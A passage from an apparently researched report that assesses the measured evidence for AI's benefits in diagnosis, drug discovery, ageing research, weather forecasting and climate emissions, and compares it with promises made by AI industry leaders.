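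It shows that a screening service can find at least as many dangerous cancers with far less work by radiologists, who are scarce in many countries. This gain is modest compared with a cure, but a randomised trial of 106,000 people supports it.

Relying on such tools may weaken doctors' own skills. A 2025 study at four Polish centres followed doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, and busier clinics might explain part of the drop, but a hospital that depends on AI should know how its doctors perform when the system is down.

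### Doctors who use language models

General-purpose models do very well on written medical cases. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that a system built on them had solved 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while a group of practising doctors solved 20%. But the doctors worked without the books, search engines and colleagues they would have in a hospital, and someone had already chosen which facts to include in each case.

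Goh and colleagues tested whether such a model helps doctors. In their 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Some doctors treated it like a search engine, and some kept their own first opinion when the model disagreed. In a second trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients after diagnosis, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so a repeat would probably find the AI further ahead, but it is unclear whether doctors using it would match its score.

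Doctors can also trust a model too much. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, while those who received unaltered advice scored about 85%.

The best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI tested an assistant built on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes as they typed and interrupted only when it found a likely serious mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits, with some clinicians using the assistant and others working without it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. By the study's estimate,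 it prevented a diagnostic error for one patient in 18.

That is an impressive result for an inexpensive tool, though OpenAI helped to run the study of its own product. The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. About 3.8% of patients in the AI group later said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a rash get better anyway, so detecting a true fall from 4.3% to 3.8% would take about 24,000 patients in each group, and more if researchers randomly assign clinicians instead of patients. Fewer errors should mean healthier patients in the long run, but nobody has measured how much healthier.

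Many doctors first use general-purpose AI as a note-taker that listens to the consultation and drafts the record. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference.

### Chatbots and the public

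Patients get less value than doctors from the same models. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

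Models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group, and were also no better at choosing between staying at home, seeing a doctor and calling an ambulance. They often left out important details or picked the wrong answer from several the model suggested. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, the models did better, so a developer who tests a medical chatbot on simulated patients is likely to overrate it.

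The study used models from 2024, and people behave differently when they are in pain themselves. Newer chatbots ask more questions, which might fill in the missing details. The study is still a strong reason to test medical chatbots on people in randomised trials before treating exam scores as evidence of a health benefit.

### Which gains come from which kind of AI

Specialised models have produced most of the measured gains in medicine. The software in MASAI only reads mammograms, AlphaFold and IsoDDE predict molecules, and Insilico's target-finding and chemistry programs were built for drug discovery. Zasocitinib is an exception, because its discovery relied more on physics than on AI. Specialised tools are also cheap by the standards of the AI boom. Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion in its three announced rounds, about 1% of what four technology companies plan to spend on buildings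 and equipment in 2026.

General-purpose models account for the fall in errors at Penda's clinics and some time saved on paperwork. Their role in drug discovery is growing but hard to isolate. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes how Nimbus now uses coding agents and scientific assistants alongside its physics simulations and machine learning. Tummino told Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that AI's real advantage is making scientists much more capable. Claude's protein binders are the clearest example of this, but they are still far from use in patients.

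Researchers designed rentosertib and zasocitinib before ChatGPT existed, so the success or failure of these drugs will be weak evidence of what the newest general-purpose models can do for medicine. The first drugs developed with substantial help from those models are still in the laboratory, and their phase 3 results are unlikely before the 2030s.

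## Ageing

Nearly every drug in clinical trials treats one disease. A treatment for ageing would act on whatever makes most diseases more likely as people get older. An adult's chance of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years, and heart disease, cancer and dementia all contribute to the rise.

If 0.4% of a group of 50-year-olds die within a year, which is typical of a rich country, and their annual death rate doubles every eight years, half of them will be dead by 82. Preventing a quarter of the deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share, would raise that age to 85. Halving the speed of ageing from 50 onwards, so that the death rate doubled every 16 years, would raise it to 99. For half of the group to reach 150, ageing would have to slow to less than an eighth of its normal speed.

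### What has been promised, and by when

Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that a lifespan of 150 was "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century and AI could fit another century of progress into a few years. He added that people who live to 150 may then reach "escape velocity". At the 2025 World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" and that AI might achieve it in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

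The term "escape velocity" is older than the AI boom. De Grey (2004) used it in *Escape Velocity* for the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. Suppose a 60-year-old can expect to live 24 more years. If medicine adds four months for each year she lives, her remaining life expectancy falls by only eight months a year, and she lives another 36 years. If it adds twelve months, her remaining life expectancy stays at 24 years.

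The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects ageing to be defeated by 2032, according to Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026). In November 2026 the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported that he expects this by 2029 and believes research already gives back about four months of life for each year that passes. In the same month, TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman had predicted major medical advances within 18 months.

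### Proteins that make cells younger

The most ambitious approach is to reset old cells. Shinya Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for work showing that four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can become any kind of cell. Partial reprogramming stops this process early, so that a nerve cell, for example, becomes younger but remains a nerve cell.

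With the natural proteins, fewer than 0.1% of cells usually convert, and the process can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes an attempt, made with Retro Biosciences, a start-up in which Altman is an investor, to improve two of these proteins. OpenAI built a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, by taking a small version of its general-purpose model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. This is some evidence that spending on the large models can help science indirectly.

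Retro's scientists used it to design new versions of SOX2, which they tested in human skin and connective-tissue cells. Over 30% of the suggestions switched on stem-cell markers better than the natural protein, although they differed from it in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. In ordinary searches, which change only a few amino acids, usually less than 10% of the new versions succeed. Nearly half of the suggestions for KLF4 beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. The best new versions of both proteins, used together, raised the markers more than 50-fold.

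That figure measures cells' progress towards becoming stem cells. A treatment for an ageing body must avoid turning cells into stem cells, because cells that lose their identity stop doing their job and can become cancerous. A second experiment came closer to testing rejuvenation. The researchers damaged cells' DNA with a drug and found fewer breaks in cells that had received the new proteins. OpenAI shows results for two new mixtures but reports a statistically significant advantage over the natural proteins for only one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. All the results come from human cells in a laboratory, some of them from three donors over 50, and OpenAI reports no tests in animals.

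### Drugs that clear worn-out cells

Some damaged cells stop dividing but do not die, and they release signals that inflame the tissue around them. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of longer lives, lists clearing these cells among the methods that have lengthened life in animals. AI is suited to searching for drugs that kill only these cells.

*Discovering small-molecule senolytics with deep neural networks* (Wong et al., 2023) tested 2,352 compounds on human cells, trained a neural network on the results and used it to score more than 800,000 others. Laboratory tests confirmed three promising compounds, one of which reduced the number of worn-out cells in the kidneys of old mice. The same year, Smer-Barreto and colleagues trained a model entirely on published results. It picked 21 compounds from a library of 4,340, and three of them worked in human cells. Both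 searches were cheap and quick, but neither study tested whether the compounds made animals live longer.

It is also uncertain whether clearing these cells helps people. In 2020 Unity Biotechnology's drug of this type, which did not come from an AI search, did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis.

### The first patients

Doctors first tried partial reprogramming in a patient in April 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes an ophthalmologist in California injecting ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A harmless virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes, all except MYC, into the nerve cells. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the drug. Ledford's *World-first* (2026) reports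 that the same three genes restored some vision in old mice and mice with glaucoma in 2020. The eye is a sensible place to start because a failure there is less likely to kill the patient. The main fear is cancer, and Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity company, told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

Life Biosciences, the company running the trial, presented results for three patients in October, according to *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026). After 56 days, none had had a serious adverse event. Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration* adds that two of the three did better on a test in which patients report faint lights across their field of vision. In both, at least 28% of the points tested improved by more than 4 decibels, enough for the patient to see a light about 2.5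 times fainter there. The company has since moved to a dose three times as large.

Those improvements are weak evidence because the trial had no untreated group, the patients knew what they had received, and people often do better on this test with practice. The safety result is also limited, since a side effect that struck 60% of patients would still have a 6% chance of appearing in none of three people. Tundra Space, which reproduces the official trial record, lists 18 participants, up to five years of follow-up and a completion date of March 2032. This first safety trial is due to finish in the same year by which Kurzweil expects medicine to have defeated ageing.

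ER-100 came from more than a decade of work by David Sinclair of Harvard and his former student Yuancheng Lu, not from the AI boom. Altos Labs, the largest start-up in the race to reverse ageing, began with $3 billion, about 0.4% of what four technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. National Geographic nevertheless describes the race as approaching the scale of AI.

### How many deaths a trial needs

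To prove that a treatment lengthens life, researchers have to compare deaths in two groups. Statisticians commonly use Schoenfeld's formula, which for two groups of equal size is:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, known as 80% power. For a 20% lower death rate, HR is 0.8 and its natural logarithm is −0.223, so the trial needs 31.4 / 0.0498, or about 630 deaths. If 2% of participants die each year, as happens at around 70, a trial of 6,300 people must run for five years. This estimate ignores both the lower death rate among treated people and the rise in everyone's risk with age, but the two roughly cancel.

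The table gives the same calculation for other effects and the number of years younger each would make a person under the eight-year doubling rule.

| Fall in death rate | Equivalent to being younger by | Deaths needed | People needed for a five-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 years | 2,830 | 28,300 |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 630 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 8 years | 65 | 650 |

The last row supports Amodei's argument that excellent drugs need only small trials. If a treatment immediately made people eight years younger, a one-year trial with about 3,300 participants could show that it works. But a treatment that only slows ageing has no immediate effect. If it halved the speed of ageing, patients would be two and a half years younger than the control group after five years, and their death rate over the whole trial would be only about 10% lower. Even a drug this effective would need a trial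 of around 28,000 people.

Researchers can shorten the wait by also counting first heart attacks, strokes and cancers. If 6% of participants a year died or had one of these, 2,100 people would be enough to detect the 20% effect. A positive result would show that a drug delays disease, but not that anyone will live to 150, because a 75-year-old who began treatment in 2026 would not reach that age until 2101. Amodei concedes in a footnote that we might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without knowing it.

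### Why an ageing clock is not a substitute

A faster measure that reliably predicted survival would remove most of this delay. Ageing clocks are the main candidates. Researchers collect samples from many people whose ages they know, and a computer learns how much weight to give each measurement. Many clocks are a simple weighted sum:

estimated age = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x might be the level of one protein in the blood, or the share of DNA copies that carry a chemical tag at a particular site. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock uses 353 such sites and has a typical error of under four years. If a 60-year-old's sample gives an estimate of 66, researchers treat the extra six years as a sign of faster ageing.

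Some ageing clocks are trained only to predict people's calendar age. A perfect one would reveal nothing about who was ageing faster, because it would return everyone's actual age. Some newer clocks are trained on later illness and death instead, and they are better at identifying people at risk. But a measure can predict death without responding properly to treatment. A treatment could improve the measure without extending life, just as dyeing grey hair removes a sign of age without making anyone live longer.

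Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. The CALERIE trial randomly assigned 220 healthy adults to eat less or to eat as usual for two years. In 2023 Waziry and colleagues reported that one DNA clock showed ageing slowing by 2% to 3%, while two others showed no clear change.

Agreement between ageing clocks can also mislead. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a study of 2,841 blood proteins from 42 people in a trial of the lung drug rentosertib, in which six clocks all indicated a younger biological age. Because all six used the same people's blood, their results are not six separate confirmations. The researchers acknowledge that the drug may have made the blood of people with lung disease look healthier as their lungs improved. Running the clocks on patients who take an ordinary drug for the same disease would help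 to settle this. If those patients also looked younger, the clocks would probably be detecting the disease rather than ageing.

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool may be a biomarker that stays reliable when researchers design treatments to change it. AI makes this more urgent, because a program that searches millions of molecules for the one that most lowers a clock's reading may find one that does so without slowing ageing. To check a clock, researchers need treatments with known effects on both the clock and survival. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people, so the first proper check needs the kind of long trial that the clock was supposed to replace.

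### Will AI break the trend?

Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that "radical life extension", which they define as life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years a year, is implausible this century. They studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on the life-extension site lifespan.io, they found that gains had slowed markedly and that, on average, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100.

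They also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% fall in death rates at every age, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% fall. The rule that death rates double with every eight years of age gives about 8% for both, so the figure for women is surprisingly high. The required fall should grow somewhat as life expectancy rises, because deaths in long-lived populations fall within a narrower range of ages and a given cut in death rates adds less time.

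Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, give a more hopeful account of recent decades. Across 450 regions of Western Europe, the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell by about half between the 1990s and 2018–19, to 55 days for men and 35 for women, but it stayed at roughly 2.5 months for men and 1.5 for women in the regions with the highest life expectancy. The slowdown elsewhere was strongly associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which suggests that many regions are failing to match what others already achieve. The limit to life expectancy may be further off than national averages imply.

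Neither study supports the promises of faster gains. Kurzweil's four months a year is more than twice the average gain for men and over three times that for women. Amodei's figure of 150 comes from extending the twentieth century's doubling of life expectancy, which, as he notes, came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Medicine can't repeat that gain. Applied to recent trends, his reasoning gives a life expectancy of a little over 100, because a century of progress at the record regions' pace, compressed into a decade by AI, would add 21 years for men and 12.5 for women.

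His best evidence is biological. He cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. In worms, silencing a single gene can nearly double it. These results show that lifespan can change, and population statistics from before any ageing drug existed cannot rule that out. But the results do not show how much it can change in people, who already live far longer than most mammals of their size. No one has yet measured AI lengthening anybody's life, so the claim that AI will break the trend depends on the belief that it will find what biologists have not.

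Aubrey de Grey objects that Olshansky and colleagues show only that large gains require a breakthrough against ageing, and give no reason to call one implausible. His objection holds for the paper's title, though the text says that its limits are not "brick walls". In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the paper changes nothing, because both men agreed from the start that he could win only with a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century.

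## Climate

AI could help with climate change by improving weather and climate predictions, so that people can prepare, and by reducing the emissions that cause the warming. National forecasting centres have run AI weather models since 2025, so anyone can check the models' record. Cutting emissions is closer to what AI's leaders promise, but the evidence that AI can do this is mostly projections.

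### How an AI weather model works

A conventional weather forecast is a simulation that requires a supercomputer. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts from the best estimate of the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each, and solves the equations of motion and heat to find the conditions a few minutes later. It repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast.

An AI model also moves forward in steps, but it replaces the equations with relationships learned from past weather. Most models learn from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by fitting a physics model to old observations from ground stations, balloons, ships and satellites. The standard one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon,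 describes how ECMWF trained its own AI model, AIFS. The model first learned from the reconstructed weather of 1979 to 2018, then from the analyses that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts. It steps forward six hours at a time:

x(t + 6 hours) = f(x(t)), x(t + 12 hours) = f(x(t + 6 hours)), and so on

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and f is a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that, given the weather at one moment, its prediction for six hours later is as close as possible to what happened. Forty years contain about 58,000 six-hour steps. A 15-day forecast applies f 60 times, so an error in an early step affects all the later ones.

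ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF (2025) reports that the AI ensemble runs over 10 times faster than the physics one and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of the energy saving comes from the AI ensemble's coarser grid, which has points 31 km apart instead of 9 km. A physics model on that grid would have about 12 times fewer columns of air and could take time steps 3.4 times as long, so it would need roughly 40 times less computing. That leaves a factor of about 25 for the AI itself, although a physics model that coarse would also forecast less well.

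Because AI forecasts take little computing power, forecasters can run many more scenarios for each storm. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its model makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and it now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm instead of 50. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly becoming very strong, a set of 50 scenarios will miss that possibility about 60% of the time, while a set of 1,000 will almost always include it.

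### The record in service

ECMWF launched a single-forecast version of its AI weather model, AIFS, in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July, and runs both alongside its physics model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI versions did better on most measures, with errors in forecasts several days ahead typically 5% to 15% smaller. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI ensemble did worse high in the atmosphere, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

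The evidence on wind is mixed. ECMWF's advisory committee noted that the AI was better at forecasting wind near the ground, especially over Europe and flat land. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the AI and physics-based ensembles on near-ground wind from July to November 2025 and found the uncorrected physics forecasts substantially better at every range. Statistical correction, which most weather services apply, removed much of the difference.

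The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that year's predictions with the storms' actual paths. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts beat most of the other models. According to NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the official forecast made four days ahead, before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica that October, was 11 nautical miles (20 km) from the storm's true position. Google DeepMind's forecasts for that storm were as good or slightly better.

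The lead grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model's forecasts of storms' paths beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Official five-day forecasts in the Atlantic missed by an average of 162 nautical miles (300 km) in 2025. Cutting that error by 30% would reduce it to 210 km, a difference that could decide whether a city needs to evacuate. On storm strength, the AI only matched the official forecasts, and an older tool that blends several models and corrects their biases did best.

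Part of the 30% comes from a choice by the human forecasters. Model forecasts can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, but officials who order evacuations need a stable forecast. Lowry explains that the Center therefore changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the Center adds that specialists use live aircraft and satellite data on a storm's structure, which the algorithms do not use.

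Google DeepMind reported in Nature in August 2026 that, in its own test on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It equates this gain with a decade of ordinary progress. The Hurricane Center's errors at one to three days had already fallen by about 75% in the past couple of decades, mostly without AI models. In live forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted a track towards Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Wallace Hogsett of the Hurricane Center warns against judging by single storms, and says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that traditional models did better on some others.

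Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people and caused $1.4 trillion of losses in 50 years, according to Google DeepMind. Nobody has yet measured how many lives the better forecasts save, and that number also depends on shelters, roads and whether people trust the warning. But the social return on an extra day's notice is probably very large compared with the cost of the model. The private return is small because Google DeepMind has released the model's code and trained weights, which weather services everywhere can use for free.

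### Where the forecasts fail

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they might be expected to do badly when a record is broken. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI models underestimated record heat more than physics models did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair, because developers train most single-forecast AI models to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a city is equally likely to reach 34°C or a record 40°C tomorrow. An AI model trained this way would forecast 37°C. It would never predict the record, but it would be wrong by only 3 degrees either way, an average squared error of 9. One run of a physics model would forecast either 34°C or 40°C and be wrong by 6 degrees half the time, an average squared error of 18.

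Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole ensembles for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. However, a standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so on this measure the AI model did about as well as a method forecasters already had. On scores that cover both the chance and the intensity of extreme heat, the AI models still beat the corrected physics forecasts.

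The result also depends on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard estimates of the actual weather in 2022, and only about half of the records in one were also records in the other. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of records entirely, and the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%. A warning system that misses half of all record heat still needs work. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which estimates how well each model could do after ideal statistical correction, also finds that the AI models do better on records.

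AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones well, but forecasting their strength is a clearer weakness. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that AIFS underestimated storms' peak winds by almost 29 knots on average in 2025, enough to make a category 4 hurricane look like a category 2. Its grid is too coarse to represent the small core of a storm. A second AI model, trained to predict the first one's mistakes, cut the average bias to 2 knots and the typical error to about a third of its previous size. ECMWF has tested the correction on past storms but still has to prove it in real-time forecasting.

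Heavy rain is hard to predict for a similar reason, since it often falls on areas smaller than one grid square. *MAUSAM* found that AI models predicted too little of the most extreme monsoon rain, which matters greatly for forecasts sent to farmers. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI can forecast rain or cyclones more extreme than any in the historical record.

AI forecasts also depend on the conventional forecasting system they appear to replace. AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF's physics model helps to produce. When ECMWF upgraded that model in May 2026, it had to adapt AIFS too, and its paper *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* shows some loss of skill, most of it in the Arctic. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts directly from measurements, without that starting estimate. It still needs satellites,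 balloons, ships and ground stations, which governments mostly pay for. If a government closed its weather stations because AI had made forecasting cheap, the AI forecasts would get worse.

### Why the climate of 2080 is a harder problem

ECMWF is now extending AI forecasts to longer ranges, and *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental ones that reach six weeks ahead. A weather forecast depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, and the influence of that state fades within a few weeks. A climate projection for 2080 instead estimates the usual weather and its extremes for a given amount of greenhouse gas in the air.

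Nobody has measurements from such a world, so an AI model has no examples to learn from, and scientists would have to wait decades to check its answer. The world is warming by about 0.25°C a decade, or 17 millionths of a degree per six-hour forecast step, so a model could ignore the warming and still make excellent weather forecasts. But a steady error of a thousandth of a degree per step, which would hardly matter over ten days, would add up to about 1.5°C in a year if nothing corrected it. Oceans and ice sheets also respond over decades or centuries, and most AI weather models leave them out.

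Hybrid models keep the physics for processes that scientists understand well. The best-known is Google's NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues described in Nature in 2024. It solves the equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network for clouds, rain and other processes too small for the grid. Its forecasts up to 15 days ahead were comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Given observed sea-surface temperatures, it also followed the climate of recent decades and produced realistic numbers of tropical cyclones, using a small fraction of the usual computing power.

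That is an advance, because scientists can run many more simulations when each one takes less computing. But a climate projection must calculate sea temperatures, and NeuralGCM was given them. Kochkov and colleagues also state that their model does not extrapolate to climates substantially different from today's, as a projection for 2080 must. Other researchers train AI to imitate physics-based climate models in much hotter conditions. Extra runs then take little computing, but the AI reproduces the errors of the models it imitates.

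### How researchers estimate the emissions AI could save

Better forecasts help people adapt to a warmer climate, but they don't slow the warming. The most cited estimate of how much AI could reduce emissions comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on energy. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA calculated that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, or about 5% of the total from energy.

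The IEA's analysts started from things companies already do with AI, such as controlling heating and cooling, tuning factory processes and planning delivery routes, and asked what would happen if whole sectors adopted them. In essence:

saving = a sector's emissions × share that AI can cut × share of the sector that adopts it

For example, if AI cuts a building's energy use by 10% and a third of buildings adopt it, the sector saves about 3%. Engineers can test the 10% in a few buildings, but the adoption rate is a guess about what millions of owners will do. The figure of 1,400 million tonnes comes from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case. The IEA warns that nothing now under way would lead to adoption on that scale, and that without changes the effect could be marginal even in 2035. People may also use some of the saving to consume more, for instance by driving further when better route planning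 makes trips cheaper.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate a much larger reduction of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. Their total includes other greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. They assume that AI will speed up the adoption of cleaner technologies, which usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then rapid. Small changes to such a curve can have large effects. For example, if a technology is on course for a 20% share in 2035 and its odds of adoption grow 35% a year, moving the curve two years earlier raises that share to 31%.

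The range in the estimate comes almost entirely from food. Electricity contributes about 1.8 billion tonnes and cars 0.5 to 0.6 billion, while meat and dairy contribute between 0.9 and 3 billion. The upper figure requires people to replace a large part of their meat and milk with alternatives that AI has helped make tastier and cheaper. AI may well help design better alternatives, but whether people eat them also depends on habit, price and farm politics.

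For *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked 154 claims about AI's benefits to the climate. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence at all. Most of the claims concerned older, specialised kinds of machine learning, and he found no case in which a popular tool such as Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verified cut in emissions. One common claim, repeated by Google, is that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced it to the consultancy BCG, which based it on its experience with clients. Environmental groups commissioned Joshi's study, and a claim without a citation may still be true. The IEA's estimate is also more careful than most of the claims he checked. Still, companies should be able to show where the savings they claim took place.

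### The electricity that data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, according to IEA figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*).

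Emissions depend on how power companies generate the electricity. In its 2025 study, the IEA attributed 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024, or about 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, data centres emitted about 210 million tonnes in 2025, and the 1,000 terawatt-hours projected for 2030 would emit about 430 million. If grids become cleaner as quickly as the IEA expected, 2030 emissions would be closer to 340 million tonnes. If gas plants supplied all the growth, at roughly 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would be about 415 million.

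The last case is plausible for the United States. eNCA cites an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, which found that gas is set to supply most of the power for newly planned data centres there. These figures do not include leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from gas wells and pipelines.

### The balance with high and low adoption

In its 2025 study, the IEA expected data centres to emit about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 500 million if AI grew much faster. The table compares, in millions of tonnes, these emissions with the full saving for that year and with a tenth of it. The tenth illustrates what the IEA means by a marginal effect.

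| Case for 2035 | AI saves | Data centres emit | Net change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High adoption, expected growth | 1,400 | 300 | −1,100 |
| High adoption, fast growth | 1,400 | 500 | −900 |
| Low adoption, expected growth | 140 | 300 | +160 |
| Low adoption, fast growth | 140 | 500 | +360 |

AI would offset the emissions of data centres by achieving about a fifth of the IEA's full saving if data centres grow as expected, and over a third if they grow faster. These shares are somewhat too high, since data centres would still run websites, video and company records without AI. If only emissions above the 2025 level count, the break-even shares fall to about 6% and 21%. Adoption is still limited, since most American firms did not use AI at all at the end of 2025.

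Stern and colleagues expect data centres and AI to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035. Even their lowest estimate of the emissions AI would save is above the top of that range. A tenth of the estimated saving would be about 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes, which would offset the emissions from data centres and AI only if they were near the bottom of the range.

The balance is worse over the whole decade because data centres emit before the savings arrive. If the savings grow steadily from nothing in 2025 to their 2035 level, and data centres' emissions follow the IEA's expected path, AI would need to achieve about 12% of the full saving over the decade to offset the extra emissions since 2025. That is twice the share it needs in 2035 alone.

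Even the high case would do little to stabilise the climate. Savings that grew to 1,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 and stayed there until 2060 would total about 42 billion tonnes. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. The savings would prevent about 0.02°C of warming, or around nine months' worth at the current pace. Savings at the upper estimate of Stern and colleagues would prevent about three years' worth, if counted entirely as carbon dioxide. Neither calculation includes breakthroughs in materials or fusion, on which the larger promise depends.

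Comparing AI's total savings with its total emissions also hides the differences between kinds of AI. The software that plans a delivery route or controls a heating system is usually small and specialised, like the weather models, and needs very little computing. Society could achieve most of the savings the IEA describes without most of the new data centres. General-purpose AI might still contribute by making such software cheaper to write and install, since slow adoption is the main obstacle, but nobody has measured how much it has helped.

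## Farming

Better weather forecasts help farmers only if they change what farmers do. AI also reaches farms through sprayers that recognise weeds, chatbots that give advice, and programs that help breeders choose plants. Of these, only the chatbots use general-purpose AI.

### Forecasting the monsoon's arrival

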